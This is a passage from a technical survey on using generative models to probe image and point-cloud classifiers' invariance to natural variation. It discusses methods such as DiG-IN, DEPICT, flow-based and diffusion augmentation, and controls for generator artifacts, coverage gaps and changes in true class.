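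FreeMCG can also map the pixels that matter most, and Kim and colleagues did test the faithfulness of these maps by removing pixels in order of their supposed importance and measuring how quickly the classifier's performance declined. It declined faster than with maps from the gradient methods they compared. This supports the maps, but removing pixels is an off-manifold change, so the test gives less information about the counterfactual images.

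### Shuffling a concept across captions

DEPICT takes concepts that people have already named and ranks them by their importance to a classifier. It requires images whose captions record those concepts, such as whether a cup has a handle and what the table under it is made of. The researcher shuffles the values of one concept among the captions, leaves the rest of each caption unchanged, and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from each caption. The concept's importance is how much less accurate the classifier is on these images than on images generated from the original captions.

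Because the ranking compares generated images with other generated images, their general difference from photographs doesn't affect it. Naming the concepts also makes the ranking easy to read, but concepts missing from the captions aren't tested. The generator may also change more than the caption specifies. If replacing "wooden table" with "metal table" also makes the cup look metallic, the table will seem more important than it is. The table will seem unimportant if the word "wooden" has no effect on the generated image, regardless of how much the classifier relies on the table.

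Rare concepts also tend to rank low. If 2% of the captions mention a chipped rim, shuffling that concept changes only about 4% of them, because a random 2% gain the chip and most of the original 2% lose it. If the other images stay the same, accuracy can fall by at most about 4 percentage points. To test for an invariance, the researcher should measure how often the output changes among images in which the concept has visibly changed, rather than across the whole dataset.

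### Generating images on which two networks disagree

A list of attributes for each classifier makes for an indirect comparison, because two networks may rank an attribute similarly and still respond differently to a particular image. DiG-IN compares two networks directly, by generating images on which they disagree as much as possible. For classifiers f and g and a class y, it maximizes

p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x),

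the difference between the probabilities that the two classifiers give to y. The image x comes from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and initially shows "a photograph of" the class. The search changes the starting noise and the text conditioning at every denoising step. Since the sampler adds no randomness of its own, the gradient of the difference can pass back through the whole process. To discourage adversarial patterns, Augustin and colleagues average the objective over random crops of the image with added noise.

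If both networks initially give y a probability near 1, the difference starts near 0. It can approach 1 only if the image changes so that g's probability for y falls close to 0 while f's stays close to 1. The final image then shows a change that alters g's decision but not f's, though a person still has to decide which network is right.

In the first comparison, f was a robust vision transformer and g was a standard one of the same size. Both were usually confident and correct on the starting images. The search produced smooth, cartoon-like objects with the same shapes but little texture. The robust network became more confident, while the standard network gave the correct class a probability of zero. The objects still belonged to their original classes, so the robust network correctly tolerated the loss of texture. When the researchers reversed the objective, the images gained richer textures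 and their shapes changed considerably. Both results fit Dunn and colleagues' suggestion that robust networks rely more on shape and ignore fine detail, although the evidence consists of selected images rather than a count of failures.

The second comparison matched CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. CLIP had no such training and classified each image by comparing it with the class names. Images that CLIP accepted and the ConvNeXt rejected included:

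- a waffle, which CLIP labeled "waffle iron";
- a stone bridge, which it labeled "steel arch bridge";
- a spoon on a wooden table, which it labeled "wooden spoon";
- the words "space bar" against a background of outer space, which it labeled "space bar".

CLIP therefore tolerates the loss of the waffle iron, the steel, the wood in the spoon and the keyboard, as long as other parts of the image match the class name. These are cases of excessive invariance, since the object that the label describes is missing. The waffle is weaker evidence than the bridge because ImageNet has no class for waffles, so CLIP had to choose a wrong label. ImageNet does have the correct label for the stone bridge, "viaduct".

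Augustin and colleagues checked these errors on real images, which most of the studies above did not do. They searched LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, for descriptions such as "an image of arch bridge", and found photographs that produced the same errors. They also found similar errors after replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer, so the errors don't depend on one choice of g. CLIP labeled 7 of ImageNet's 50 validation images of viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge". This shows that the error occurs without a generator, but the sample is too small to estimate its frequency precisely.

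The third comparison, between two ImageNet classifiers, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, showed a subtler difference. One search produced images of empty wine glasses, which the ConvNeXt labeled "goblet" and the transformer "red wine". Augustin and colleagues consider both labels wrong because the images contain no object from the ImageNet classes. The transformer seems to label a wine glass "red wine" even when there is no wine in it. The method can't find faults that both networks share.

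### Counterfactual images from DiG-IN

The same framework can make counterfactual images for a single classifier. It recovers a photograph's starting noise, replaces the original class name in an automatic caption with the target class name, and adjusts the image to raise the classifier's probability for the target. It also penalizes changes outside a mask around the main object.

The counterfactual images show how viaducts that CLIP had labeled "steel arch bridge" would have to look for CLIP to label them correctly. The arches changed shape, which suggests that CLIP separates these classes partly by shape. But the mask keeps the background fixed, so an unchanged background is not evidence that CLIP ignores it.

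In a user study of randomly selected images, people judged 76.0% of DiG-IN's counterfactual images realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. They found meaningful features of the target class in 81.3% of DiG-IN's images and 63.7% of DVCE's, and judged that 89.1% of DiG-IN's and 73.8% of DVCE's changed mostly the main object. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

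These figures measure how the images look to people, not whether the images reveal what the classifier uses. The new caption already names the target class, so Stable Diffusion could add some target features without any influence from the classifier. Kim and colleagues recommend generators without text conditioning for this reason. Augustin and colleagues note that changing only the caption often leaves the classifier with low confidence and alters the image more than necessary. Comparing images before and after the classifier's guidance would show which changes came from the classifier.

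To investigate backgrounds, the researchers reversed the mask to protect the object and changed an internal unit's activation. One unit of an ImageNet classifier responded to sand. Increasing its activation added sand around a fiddler crab, while reducing it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, although the crab looked almost the same. In a related test, the researchers increased a component associated with great white sharks in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The water's surface changed, and the classifier labeled both images "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

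## How training shapes the response to natural variation

Most comparisons so far used networks that differed in several ways at once, so they show that networks ignore different things but don't explain why. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one part of training and measure the response again. The training objective is one possible cause, since self-supervised networks develop much of their invariance in a projector that engineers later discard. Other studies have varied the amount of data, the penalty on sensitivity, and the perturbed images used for training.

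### Common and rare classes

A change in lighting affects a goblet in much the same way as it affects a cup. A network that has seen thousands of cups in different light could therefore apply what it learned to goblets, even if it has seen only five. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks do this. For each class, they averaged

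D_KL[P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′)]

over many images x and transformed copies x′, where P(·|x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives to x. A value of zero means complete invariance.

To know exactly how x′ differs from x, the researchers built their own datasets from Kuzushiji-49, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. In one dataset, they rotated every training image by a random angle. In another, they gave each image a background of random brightness, and in a third they thickened or thinned the strokes. They then removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They repeated this with 30 different orderings of the classes, so that no character was always common or always rare.

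In all three datasets, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. They had been trained on thousands of rotated characters, but rotating a character from a rare class still changed their output much more than rotating one from a common class. A ResNet and a simpler convolutional network gave similar results. Showing the rare classes more often late in training reduced the difference but did not remove it, probably because this repeats the same few images without adding new rotations or backgrounds.

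The small classes also had fewer original characters, which could have explained the result. As a control, Zhou and colleagues started every class with five characters and enlarged some classes only by adding transformed copies of those five. The trend was the same, so the number of different characters is not the main cause.

Part of the trend may still come from using divergence as the measure. With two classes, a fall in the score margin from 10 to 9 gives a divergence of about 0.00003, while a fall from 1 to 0 gives 0.11. If the networks were less confident about rare classes, the same change in their scores would produce a larger divergence. The control doesn't rule this out, because its larger classes also appeared more often in training. Measuring the distance between representations as well would help separate sensitivity from low confidence.

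### Adding variation from a learned generator

Zhou and colleagues trained a generator called MUNIT on the whole dataset to give the rare classes more variety. The generator takes an image and a random style code and returns an altered version of the image. It receives no class label, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to every class. The team then used the altered images as extra training data, each with the label of the image it came from.

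The method made invariance more even across classes for the characters with varied backgrounds or strokes. Invariance improved most for the smallest classes. It sometimes fell for the largest, probably because the generated images were imperfect. The researchers did not try the method on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

They tested accuracy on photographs of German traffic signs, which vary in lighting and background, but did not measure invariance to lighting directly. The generator learned to change the lighting, the background and the color of the signs. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over classes. All the networks saw rare classes more often late in training. LDAM is a loss designed for unbalanced classes, and RandAugment automatically applies random combinations of hand-chosen edits.

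| Images | Loss | No generated changes | Generated changes | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Standard | 64.5% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Traffic signs | LDAM | 77.3% | 81.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 74.3% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LDAM | 76.7% | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 41.0% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LDAM | 43.2% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

The generator helped in every row, but on CIFAR the hand-chosen edits did better with the standard loss. The generator brought no gain on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species, where altering an image without changing its class may be harder for a generator. The results also depended on which images the team altered. For traffic signs with the standard loss, altering only classes with fewer than 25 images gave the 75.2%, while altering all classes gave 66.2%.

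These gains in accuracy do not measure invariance to any particular change. For the characters with varied backgrounds, training with LDAM gave 54.1% accuracy. Adding unlimited examples of the true background change raised this only to 54.5%, but the generator's images raised it to 58.9%. Most of the generator's benefit must therefore have come from something other than the background changes, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator had also learned natural variation in the handwriting.

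### Why noise training acts mainly off the manifold

Training on noisy or attacked pixels leads to a different pattern. The gradient of a standard network usually looks like static. The gradients of robust networks often show recognizable parts of the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this by how the networks respond to off-manifold noise. For a single output f, they consider the ratio

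ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it perpendicular to the data manifold. A low ρ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the response.

They prove that, for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. In the earlier three-coordinate example, ρ is 0.64 for classifier A, whose score is 3x₁ + 4x₃, and zero for classifier B. A network unaffected by off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient made up of patterns in which natural images vary, which explains why the gradient looks recognizable.

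The same example shows how training can lower ρ without any information about the manifold. Suppose the training loss penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which is 25 for A. Every training image has x₃ = 0, so removing the weight of 4 lowers the penalty to 9 without changing the score of any training image. Reducing the weight of 3 would also lower the penalty, but make the classes harder to tell apart. A moderate penalty therefore mostly reduces the off-manifold part of the gradient, even though it treats all directions equally. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues support this with experiments rather than a proof.

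### The signal manifold

A perfect classifier should ignore some natural variation, such as a change of table under the cup. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image's pixels into a signal, which gives information about the class, and a distractor, which gives none. If every class appears on the same mix of tables, the cup is the signal and the table is the distractor. The researchers call the set of natural variations in the signal the "signal manifold".

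They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of each class. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log probability for class i is

∇ ln p(i|x) = ∇ ln p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ ln p(x|j).

The probabilities p(j|x) add up to one, so anything that contributes equally to the gradient for every class cancels out. The table contributes equally for every class, so only changes to the cup remain.

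The proof assumes that each ∇ ln p(x|j) is tangent to the data manifold. If all the classes share one manifold, any perpendicular component that the gradients have in common would cancel even if this assumption failed. But Brown and colleagues found that image datasets are better described by several disconnected manifolds. If the classes lie on separate manifolds, their gradients can point toward different ones, and the combined gradient may not be tangent to any of them.

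Dividing the image by pixels is also restrictive, because it can separate the cup from the table but not the cup's shape from the light falling on it. In a dataset with many classes, the background usually gives some information about the class, so there may be no distractor.

The researchers tested the idea with a known distractor by placing a letter A above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust network.

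### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

In their main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of noise or increasingly strong penalties on sensitivity. They estimated the tangent space at each photograph with an autoencoder with a 128-number code. They then took random steps of equal length inside and perpendicular to this space and measured how much the class probabilities changed.

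With little or no penalty, the networks responded more to off-manifold steps than to on-manifold ones, a regime the researchers call weak robustness. As the penalty grew, the off-manifold response fell while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. Once the off-manifold response was smaller than the on-manifold response, the networks were in the "Bayes-aligned" regime and still accurate. Still stronger penalties also reduced the on-manifold response, and accuracy fell steeply. This is excessive robustness, since the network no longer responds to changes that distinguish the classes.

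The team judged how natural the gradients were by using a perceptual distance to compare them with the score of a diffusion model. The gradients resembled the score most in the middle regime. Adversarially trained networks showed the same rise and fall on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

The order of the regimes is well supported, but the measurements do not establish everything the name "Bayes-aligned" implies. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 values, so if a network responds equally to equal steps on and off the manifold, 96% of its gradient's squared length lies outside a 128-dimensional tangent space. For half of it to lie inside, the on-manifold response would have to be about 4.8 times the off-manifold response. The score also describes natural variation in the background, so a gradient that resembles it is not necessarily restricted to the signal.

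The result also depends on the autoencoder, whose 128-number code leaves out many fine details. A network that learned to ignore natural texture would therefore appear to have become robust off the manifold. This may be happening, since Dunn and colleagues' results suggest that robust networks ignore fine detail.

Noise training made Buzhinsky and colleagues' face classifiers much more tolerant of pixel changes but not of latent ones. The account helps explain this difference, because the training may have mainly removed sensitivity to off-manifold changes.

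### Training on perturbations from a reversible flow

If training on pixel noise mostly teaches a network to ignore off-manifold changes, training on latent perturbations might teach it about natural ones. Stutz and colleagues, who regard on-manifold robustness as essentially generalization, trained classifiers on latent attacks made with VAE-GANs. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021), Yüksel, Stich and colleagues argue that this method struggled on real photographs because VAE-GANs reconstruct images only approximately.

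They used a normalizing flow called Glow instead, which avoids this error. They made random perturbations by adding a little noise to the code, and adversarial ones by taking three gradient steps in the code to increase the classifier's loss. They recalculated the adversarial steps as the classifier learned. In both cases, the altered image kept its original label.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after training on 5% or all of the training images. Cutout hides a square patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

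| Training | 5% of images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Common augmentation | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| VAE-GAN perturbations | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| Cutout | 66.8% | 96.0% |
| Mixup | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| Random flow perturbations | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial flow perturbations | 80.4% | 96.6% |

Training with the VAE-GAN method gave lower accuracy than common augmentation, by 5.2 points with little data and 1.0 point with all of it, but higher accuracy than training without augmentation. Yüksel and colleagues report this as the method lowering accuracy. They tuned cutout and mixup for this dataset but ran the VAE-GAN method with settings chosen for another.

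The adversarial flow perturbations clearly helped, especially with little data. It is less certain that exact reversibility was the reason, because the flow and the VAE-GAN differ in many other ways. The researchers leave separating these effects to future work.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the perturbations have to follow the data manifold. They trained classifiers on 5% of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and reached 81.2% accuracy without perturbations. Adversarial perturbations from a flow trained on SVHN raised this to 86.9%. Perturbations from a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, raised it to 90.5%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that useful changes transfer between datasets. But the flow trained without house numbers helped more than the one trained on them, so at least part of the benefit probably comes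 from something other than an accurate model of how house numbers vary.

The team also measured how differently trained networks responded to latent changes on CIFAR-10. The first column is approximate because it comes from the relative accuracy losses that the paper reports.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random latent changes | Adversarial latent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 90.5% | 58.8% |
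| Pixel attacks | 85% | 76.9% | 36.2% |
| Random latent changes | 96% | 94.1% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial latent changes | 97% | 94.6% | 76.4% |

Training on latent changes made the networks more tolerant of them. This is direct evidence that training can create the intended invariance, although the changes used for training and testing came from the same kind of flow. Testing on changes from a different generator would show whether the networks had learned to tolerate natural variation more broadly.

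The network trained on pixel attacks lost the most accuracy, although Srinivas and colleagues observed a roughly constant on-manifold response. The two studies measured different things, and a network that responds no more strongly than before can still change its label more often if it was less confident to begin with. This network's lower accuracy suggests that many photographs were already near a decision boundary. Small steps in a flow's full-length code can also include off-manifold changes.

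### Training on partly denoised photographs

Diffusion models are another source of training images. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, then uses Tweedie's formula to estimate the clean image in a single step. The classifier trains on both the original images and these estimates, with the same labels. A single step takes much less computation than full denoising, and the diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet, so the method uses no extra photographs.

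At high noise levels, the estimate may no longer show the original object. For example, some estimates made from a photograph of a dog looked more like buildings. Training on wrong labels normally harms a classifier, but Sastry and colleagues argue that it does little damage here because the mislabeled images are also visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about poor images. As they predicted, networks trained this way became less confident as the noise level rose. Full denoising could instead produce a sharp building labeled "dog", with no visible sign that the label was unreliable.

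ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs. With these corruptions at their highest strength, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 20.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.2% to 76.0%. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.8% on the corrupted images and fell from 83.7% to 83.6% on the ordinary ones.

Across all the networks tested, including some trained with other augmentations, accuracy rose most on blurred images, by 4.9 percentage points. It rose by 2.5 points on noisy images, 1.0 on images with simulated weather, and 0.8 on those with digital distortions. Single-step estimates are often blurry, so the gain on blurred images may simply reflect training on blurry images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, both ResNet-50 and the vision transformer gained 1.4 points.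 This is better evidence that the networks tolerate changes unlike those in training, but the effect is small.

These results don't show which of the two methods is better, because the datasets, classifiers and tests all differed. Adversarial flow perturbations raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1.4 points over common augmentation with all the training data, and by 16.3 points with 5% of it. Diffuse-and-denoise training left accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs almost unchanged and improved accuracy on corrupted ones. A fair comparison would require training the same classifier on the same photographs with each method and running both sets of tests.

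Sastry and colleagues also found recognizable patterns in the classifier's gradient when they backpropagated it through the denoising step to the noisy image. They showed that this backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. The patterns came mainly from this multiplication, so they are not evidence that the classifier's own gradient had become more natural. FreeMCG uses covariance in a similar way.

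### When "manifold" means the surface of one object

Work on point clouds, three-dimensional scans that represent an object as a list of points on its surface, appears to recommend the opposite of off-manifold robustness. Alonso, Li and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Defenses* that a robust classifier should respond weakly to changes along the manifold and strongly to changes away from it. Srinivas and colleagues associate accurate, robust classifiers with the reverse.

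The conflict arises mostly because the two groups use the word "manifold" differently. Alonso and colleagues use it to mean the surface of a single object, while Srinivas and colleagues use it to mean the set of natural inputs. Suppose a scan of a cup has 2,048 points. Each point can slide along the surface in two directions, and any such slide produces another plausible scan of the same cup. In the terms used for photographs, these slides are on-manifold nuisance changes, which a classifier should ignore.

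Moving points away from the surface can have two effects. If neighboring points move together, the cup may widen into a bowl. This change is also on-manifold, but it is semantic, so the classifier should respond to it. If each point moves independently, the result is an off-manifold ragged cloud that resembles no real object. The advice to respond strongly away from the surface makes sense only for the first kind of change.

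The training method, called MAPR, does not apply that advice literally. It makes a second copy of each scan by rotating it slightly and moving every point by a small random amount. On average, a third of the squared length of these random movements is perpendicular to the surface, so the network also learns to tolerate some independent movement away from it. No generative model is involved. The training penalizes

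D(p, q) / (‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + ε),

where p and q are the class probabilities for the original scan X and the copy X′, and D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Φ lists measurements of local shape, such as curvature, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A change in the output therefore costs more when the local shape has hardly changed. The network also receives the shape measurements as additional inputs.

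Alonso and colleagues tested five types of network with eight attacks that move, add or remove points. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, MAPR raised average accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 67.1%, compared with 57.5% for adversarial training. On ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, MAPR raised this average from 25.9% to 34.8%, compared with 31.6% for adversarial training. For one network, PointNet++, accuracy on unaltered real scans fell from 79.5% to 74.6%.

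On ModelNet40, adding only the shape measurements barely changed average accuracy under attack, which was 47.1%. Adding only the penalty raised it to 53.8%, so most of the improvement required both.

These figures show that the networks became harder to fool, but they don't directly compare how the networks respond to changes along the surface and away from it. The closest evidence comes from an attack designed to preserve the local shape. On ModelNet40, MAPR improved accuracy against this attack by 21.2 points, about the same as its average gain of 20.0 points across all eight attacks. The benefit therefore doesn't seem specific to changes that keep the surface intact. A direct test would move the points by equal distances along the surface and away from it, and compare the changes in the network's output.

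## Telling the classifier's invariance from the generator's errors

A generator produced nearly all the images in these experiments, so the results depend on both the generator and the classifier. If the label stays "cup" whenever the table changes, the classifier may ignore tables, or the generator may never have produced a table that would change the label. If the label changes, the classifier may be responding to the table or to a smudge that the generator left on the cup. Telling these explanations apart takes extra measurements.

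### Traces of generation

Chai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021), wanted to improve classification by averaging a classifier's predictions on a photograph and 31 generated variants. This only works if the classifier classifies a reconstruction much as it does the photograph. They inverted each photograph of a face with StyleGAN2, using an encoder to estimate its latent code and 500 steps of optimization to improve the estimate. A smile classifier was 93.6% accurate on the photographs, 93.4% on the optimized reconstructions, and still 92.2% on reconstructions from the encoder's initial estimates.

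Harder datasets gave much worse results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the photographs to 84.7% on the reconstructions, and Chai and colleagues also report a substantial loss on ImageNet. A researcher who compared edited CIFAR-10 images with the original photographs would attribute about 10 points of error to the edit even if the edit had no effect. The unedited reconstruction is the right baseline, and latent reconstruction accuracy shows how much the choice of baseline matters for a given generator.

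The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 has two possible causes. The classifier may react to faint traces left by the generator, or the reconstruction may no longer show the object. Chai and colleagues suspect that the reconstructions did not preserve the true class well enough. Asking people to label the reconstructions would distinguish between these causes. They also narrowed the gap by training their classifiers on generated images, but that remedy is unsuitable for probing because it changes the classifier being probed.

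In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) included a control of this kind when they edited backgrounds. They added noise to 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, then removed it with a diffusion model guided to make the background more detailed. At each step they pasted the animal back in, so it hardly changed. For the control, they ran the same procedure without the guidance. The table gives the accuracy lost in each case, in percentage points, and the last column gives the loss with guidance minus the loss in the control.

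| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Loss without guidance | Loss with more complex background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 4.86 | 4.17 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 13.35 | 11.38 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 81.96% | 0.66 | 13.62 | 12.96 |
| CLIP | 80.01% | 4.88 | 15.28 | 10.40 |

Li and colleagues consider the loss without guidance negligible. That is reasonable for most of the networks they tested, but for CLIP this loss is almost a third of the total. Subtracting it changes two comparisons with the standard ResNet-50. CLIP goes from looking more sensitive to complex backgrounds than the standard network to looking less sensitive. The robust ResNet-50, which looked about as sensitive as the standard one, now loses 1.6 points more. The subtraction is approximate because the two losses may not be additive. The control also redraws the background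 slightly, so subtracting its loss may remove some of the background's real effect.

An unedited reconstruction also lacks the traces that editing adds. To check for these, the researcher can make a sham edit, which puts the image through the same process without changing the property under study. For example, the generator could redraw the same wooden table with different random noise. If the classifier's output changes as much for this table as for a metal one, its response to the metal table is not evidence that it is sensitive to the material.

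Artifacts left by the generator can also make a classifier look invariant. Suppose a smudge causes the classifier to label the reconstruction and every edited version "bowl". The label then stays the same because of the smudge, even if the classifier would otherwise respond to the edits. Researchers should therefore test invariance only on reconstructions that the classifier labels correctly, and report how many images this excludes.

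### Variation that the generator never produces

A generator can't be used to test how a classifier responds to things the generator never produces. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such gaps in GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compared the average area that each kind of object covered. They compared two sets of real photographs in the same way to see how much difference could arise by chance.

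The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. To see what happened to these objects, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing them and searched for the generator's closest match. Searching the latent codes of a large GAN often gets stuck, so they searched the inputs to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce an object, neither can the whole generator. In the matches, large human figures and the parallel lines of fences were missing rather than badly drawn, and the rest of the scene looked normal.

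This is a serious problem for a probe because the researcher can't detect it from the images. A church classifier that failed whenever someone stood in front of the door could pass every test. The generator behind the heart-position result may have had a similar gap for right-sided hearts.

Better generators have smaller gaps. Bau and colleagues summarized the differences in object areas as a single distance, which was 428.4 for the weakest of three bedroom generators and 22.6 for the best, StyleGAN. But StyleGAN's images still contained too few doors, wardrobes and people. Li and colleagues found that their diffusion model produced poor images of people, and they restricted their dataset to animals. Their results therefore don't show how a network responds to the background behind a person.

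Inversion can further narrow the range of images tested. The faces that Chai and colleagues reconstructed worst contained text, large headgear or objects other than the face. The cat and car photographs that were difficult to reconstruct had detailed textures, complex backgrounds or unusual poses. A researcher who discards poor reconstructions may be left with ordinary pictures, on which the classifier is least likely to fail.

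A second generator helps if its gaps differ from the first's, which is more likely if its design and training data differ too. Held-out real photographs are a stronger control because they don't depend on any generator. For ObjectNet, a collection with 313 classes, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Li and colleagues object that such photographs also differ from ImageNet in other ways, so it is hard to tell why accuracy falls. That is a good reason to use both photographs, to check whether a failure occurs outside the generator, and controlled edits, to help find its cause.

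### Changes that alter the true class

Even if the generator leaves no traces and covers everything, a classifier may be wrong to keep its label constant. To create invariance-based adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues changed handwritten digits until people read them differently, then checked whether classifiers' labels changed too. They didn't use a generative model. They changed each MNIST digit toward the closest training image of another class, after allowing for small shifts and rotations. In one version they changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of 784 on average in the successful cases. In another they could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

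Forty people labeled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. The last two columns of the table cover only images whose label changed for people, and show how often a standard network and a robust one trained on pixel changes of up to 0.3 agreed with the new label.

| Permitted change | New human label | Standard network agrees | Robust network agrees |
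|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| All pixels, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Each row started from only 100 digits, so the 0% is based on roughly 20 images. But the difference has the same direction in every row, and the other robust networks also agreed with people less often than the standard network did.

The most striking case is a network whose designers had proved that it would give at least 87% of the test digits their original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. People gave 88% of these a new label, and the network's label matched theirs on 12%. The proof is correct, but the original label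 it guarantees is often wrong after such changes because people now see a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable when pixel distance doesn't match human judgment. Suppose a photograph of a cup is 5 units from a picture of a bowl and 8 units from the same cup in different light. If a network keeps its label only for changes smaller than 5 units, it may fail when the light changes. Extending the range to 8 units fixes this, but the network must then call the bowl a cup. With a range between 5 and 8, it already gets the bowl wrong and may still get the light wrong. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the problem, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

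The argument concerns networks that resist every change within a fixed distance. It doesn't prove that any particular robust network is worse than a standard one, since a standard network can have both faults. The evidence that some robust networks are worse comes from the digits, where networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the standard network. For photographs, the paper gives examples but no measurements.

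The tradeoff applies to labels but not necessarily to representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images of different classes with nearly the same class scores are harder to find for robust networks. This agrees with Teterwak and colleagues' finding that samples generated from a robust network's scores vary less. A robust network's decisions can therefore be too invariant within a small pixel distance even though its scores retain more information than a non-robust network's.

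Having people label the generated images controls for changes in meaning. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 participants for this. Two people judged each image, either choosing a class or rejecting the image as invalid. The study did not rely on automatic validators because these check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still belongs to its original class. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes an earlier human study by Riccio and Tonella, in which generated images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. The apparent failures of an accurate classifier therefore need particularly careful checking.

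The 2024 benchmark asked people only about images that caused a misclassification. To support a claim of invariance, people also have to label the images on which the network's answer stayed the same, because excessive invariance can only appear there. These labelers also need to know the task. Chai and colleagues found that small changes in color were harmless for many facial attributes but could contradict the labels "black hair" and "brown hair".

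### Blind spots shared with the checking network

Researchers often use another network to check that generated images are realistic. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet. If the features of the two sets have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2}),

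where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower values are better, and zero means that the features have the same means and covariances, whatever the images look like.

Rousselot and colleagues tested this weakness by sampling from the fibers of the PyTorch version of InceptionV3 itself. They then computed FID with that version and with the TensorFlow version, for which FID was designed. They also computed both FIDs for samples from the fibers of DINOv2. The last column gives the top-5 accuracy of a separate ConvNeXt classifier, which is the share of images for which the right class was among its five best guesses.

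| Images | FID, PyTorch | FID, TensorFlow | ConvNeXt top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from Inception's fibers | 3.81 | 33.52 | 51.5% |
| Samples from DINOv2's fibers | 29.68 | 28.34 | 81.2% |
| Diffusion model without guidance | not reported | 26.21 | not reported |
| Real ImageNet photographs | not applicable | not applicable | 95.6% |

The PyTorch score of 3.81 follows from how the researchers made the samples. Guidance brought each sample's PyTorch features close to those of a real photograph, so the features of the whole set had nearly the right means and covariances. Differences between the samples and the photographs that don't change these features could not raise the score. Many of those differences did change the TensorFlow version's features, which are computed somewhat differently. The DINOv2 samples rule out the simpler explanation that the PyTorch version gives lower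 scores to everything. By the TensorFlow score, the samples from Inception's fibers were worse than the diffusion model's ordinary output.

Guidance follows the network's gradient, so some of the gap may come from adversarial pixel patterns that affect one version more than the other. Either way, the network that guided the images is an unreliable test of whether they are realistic.

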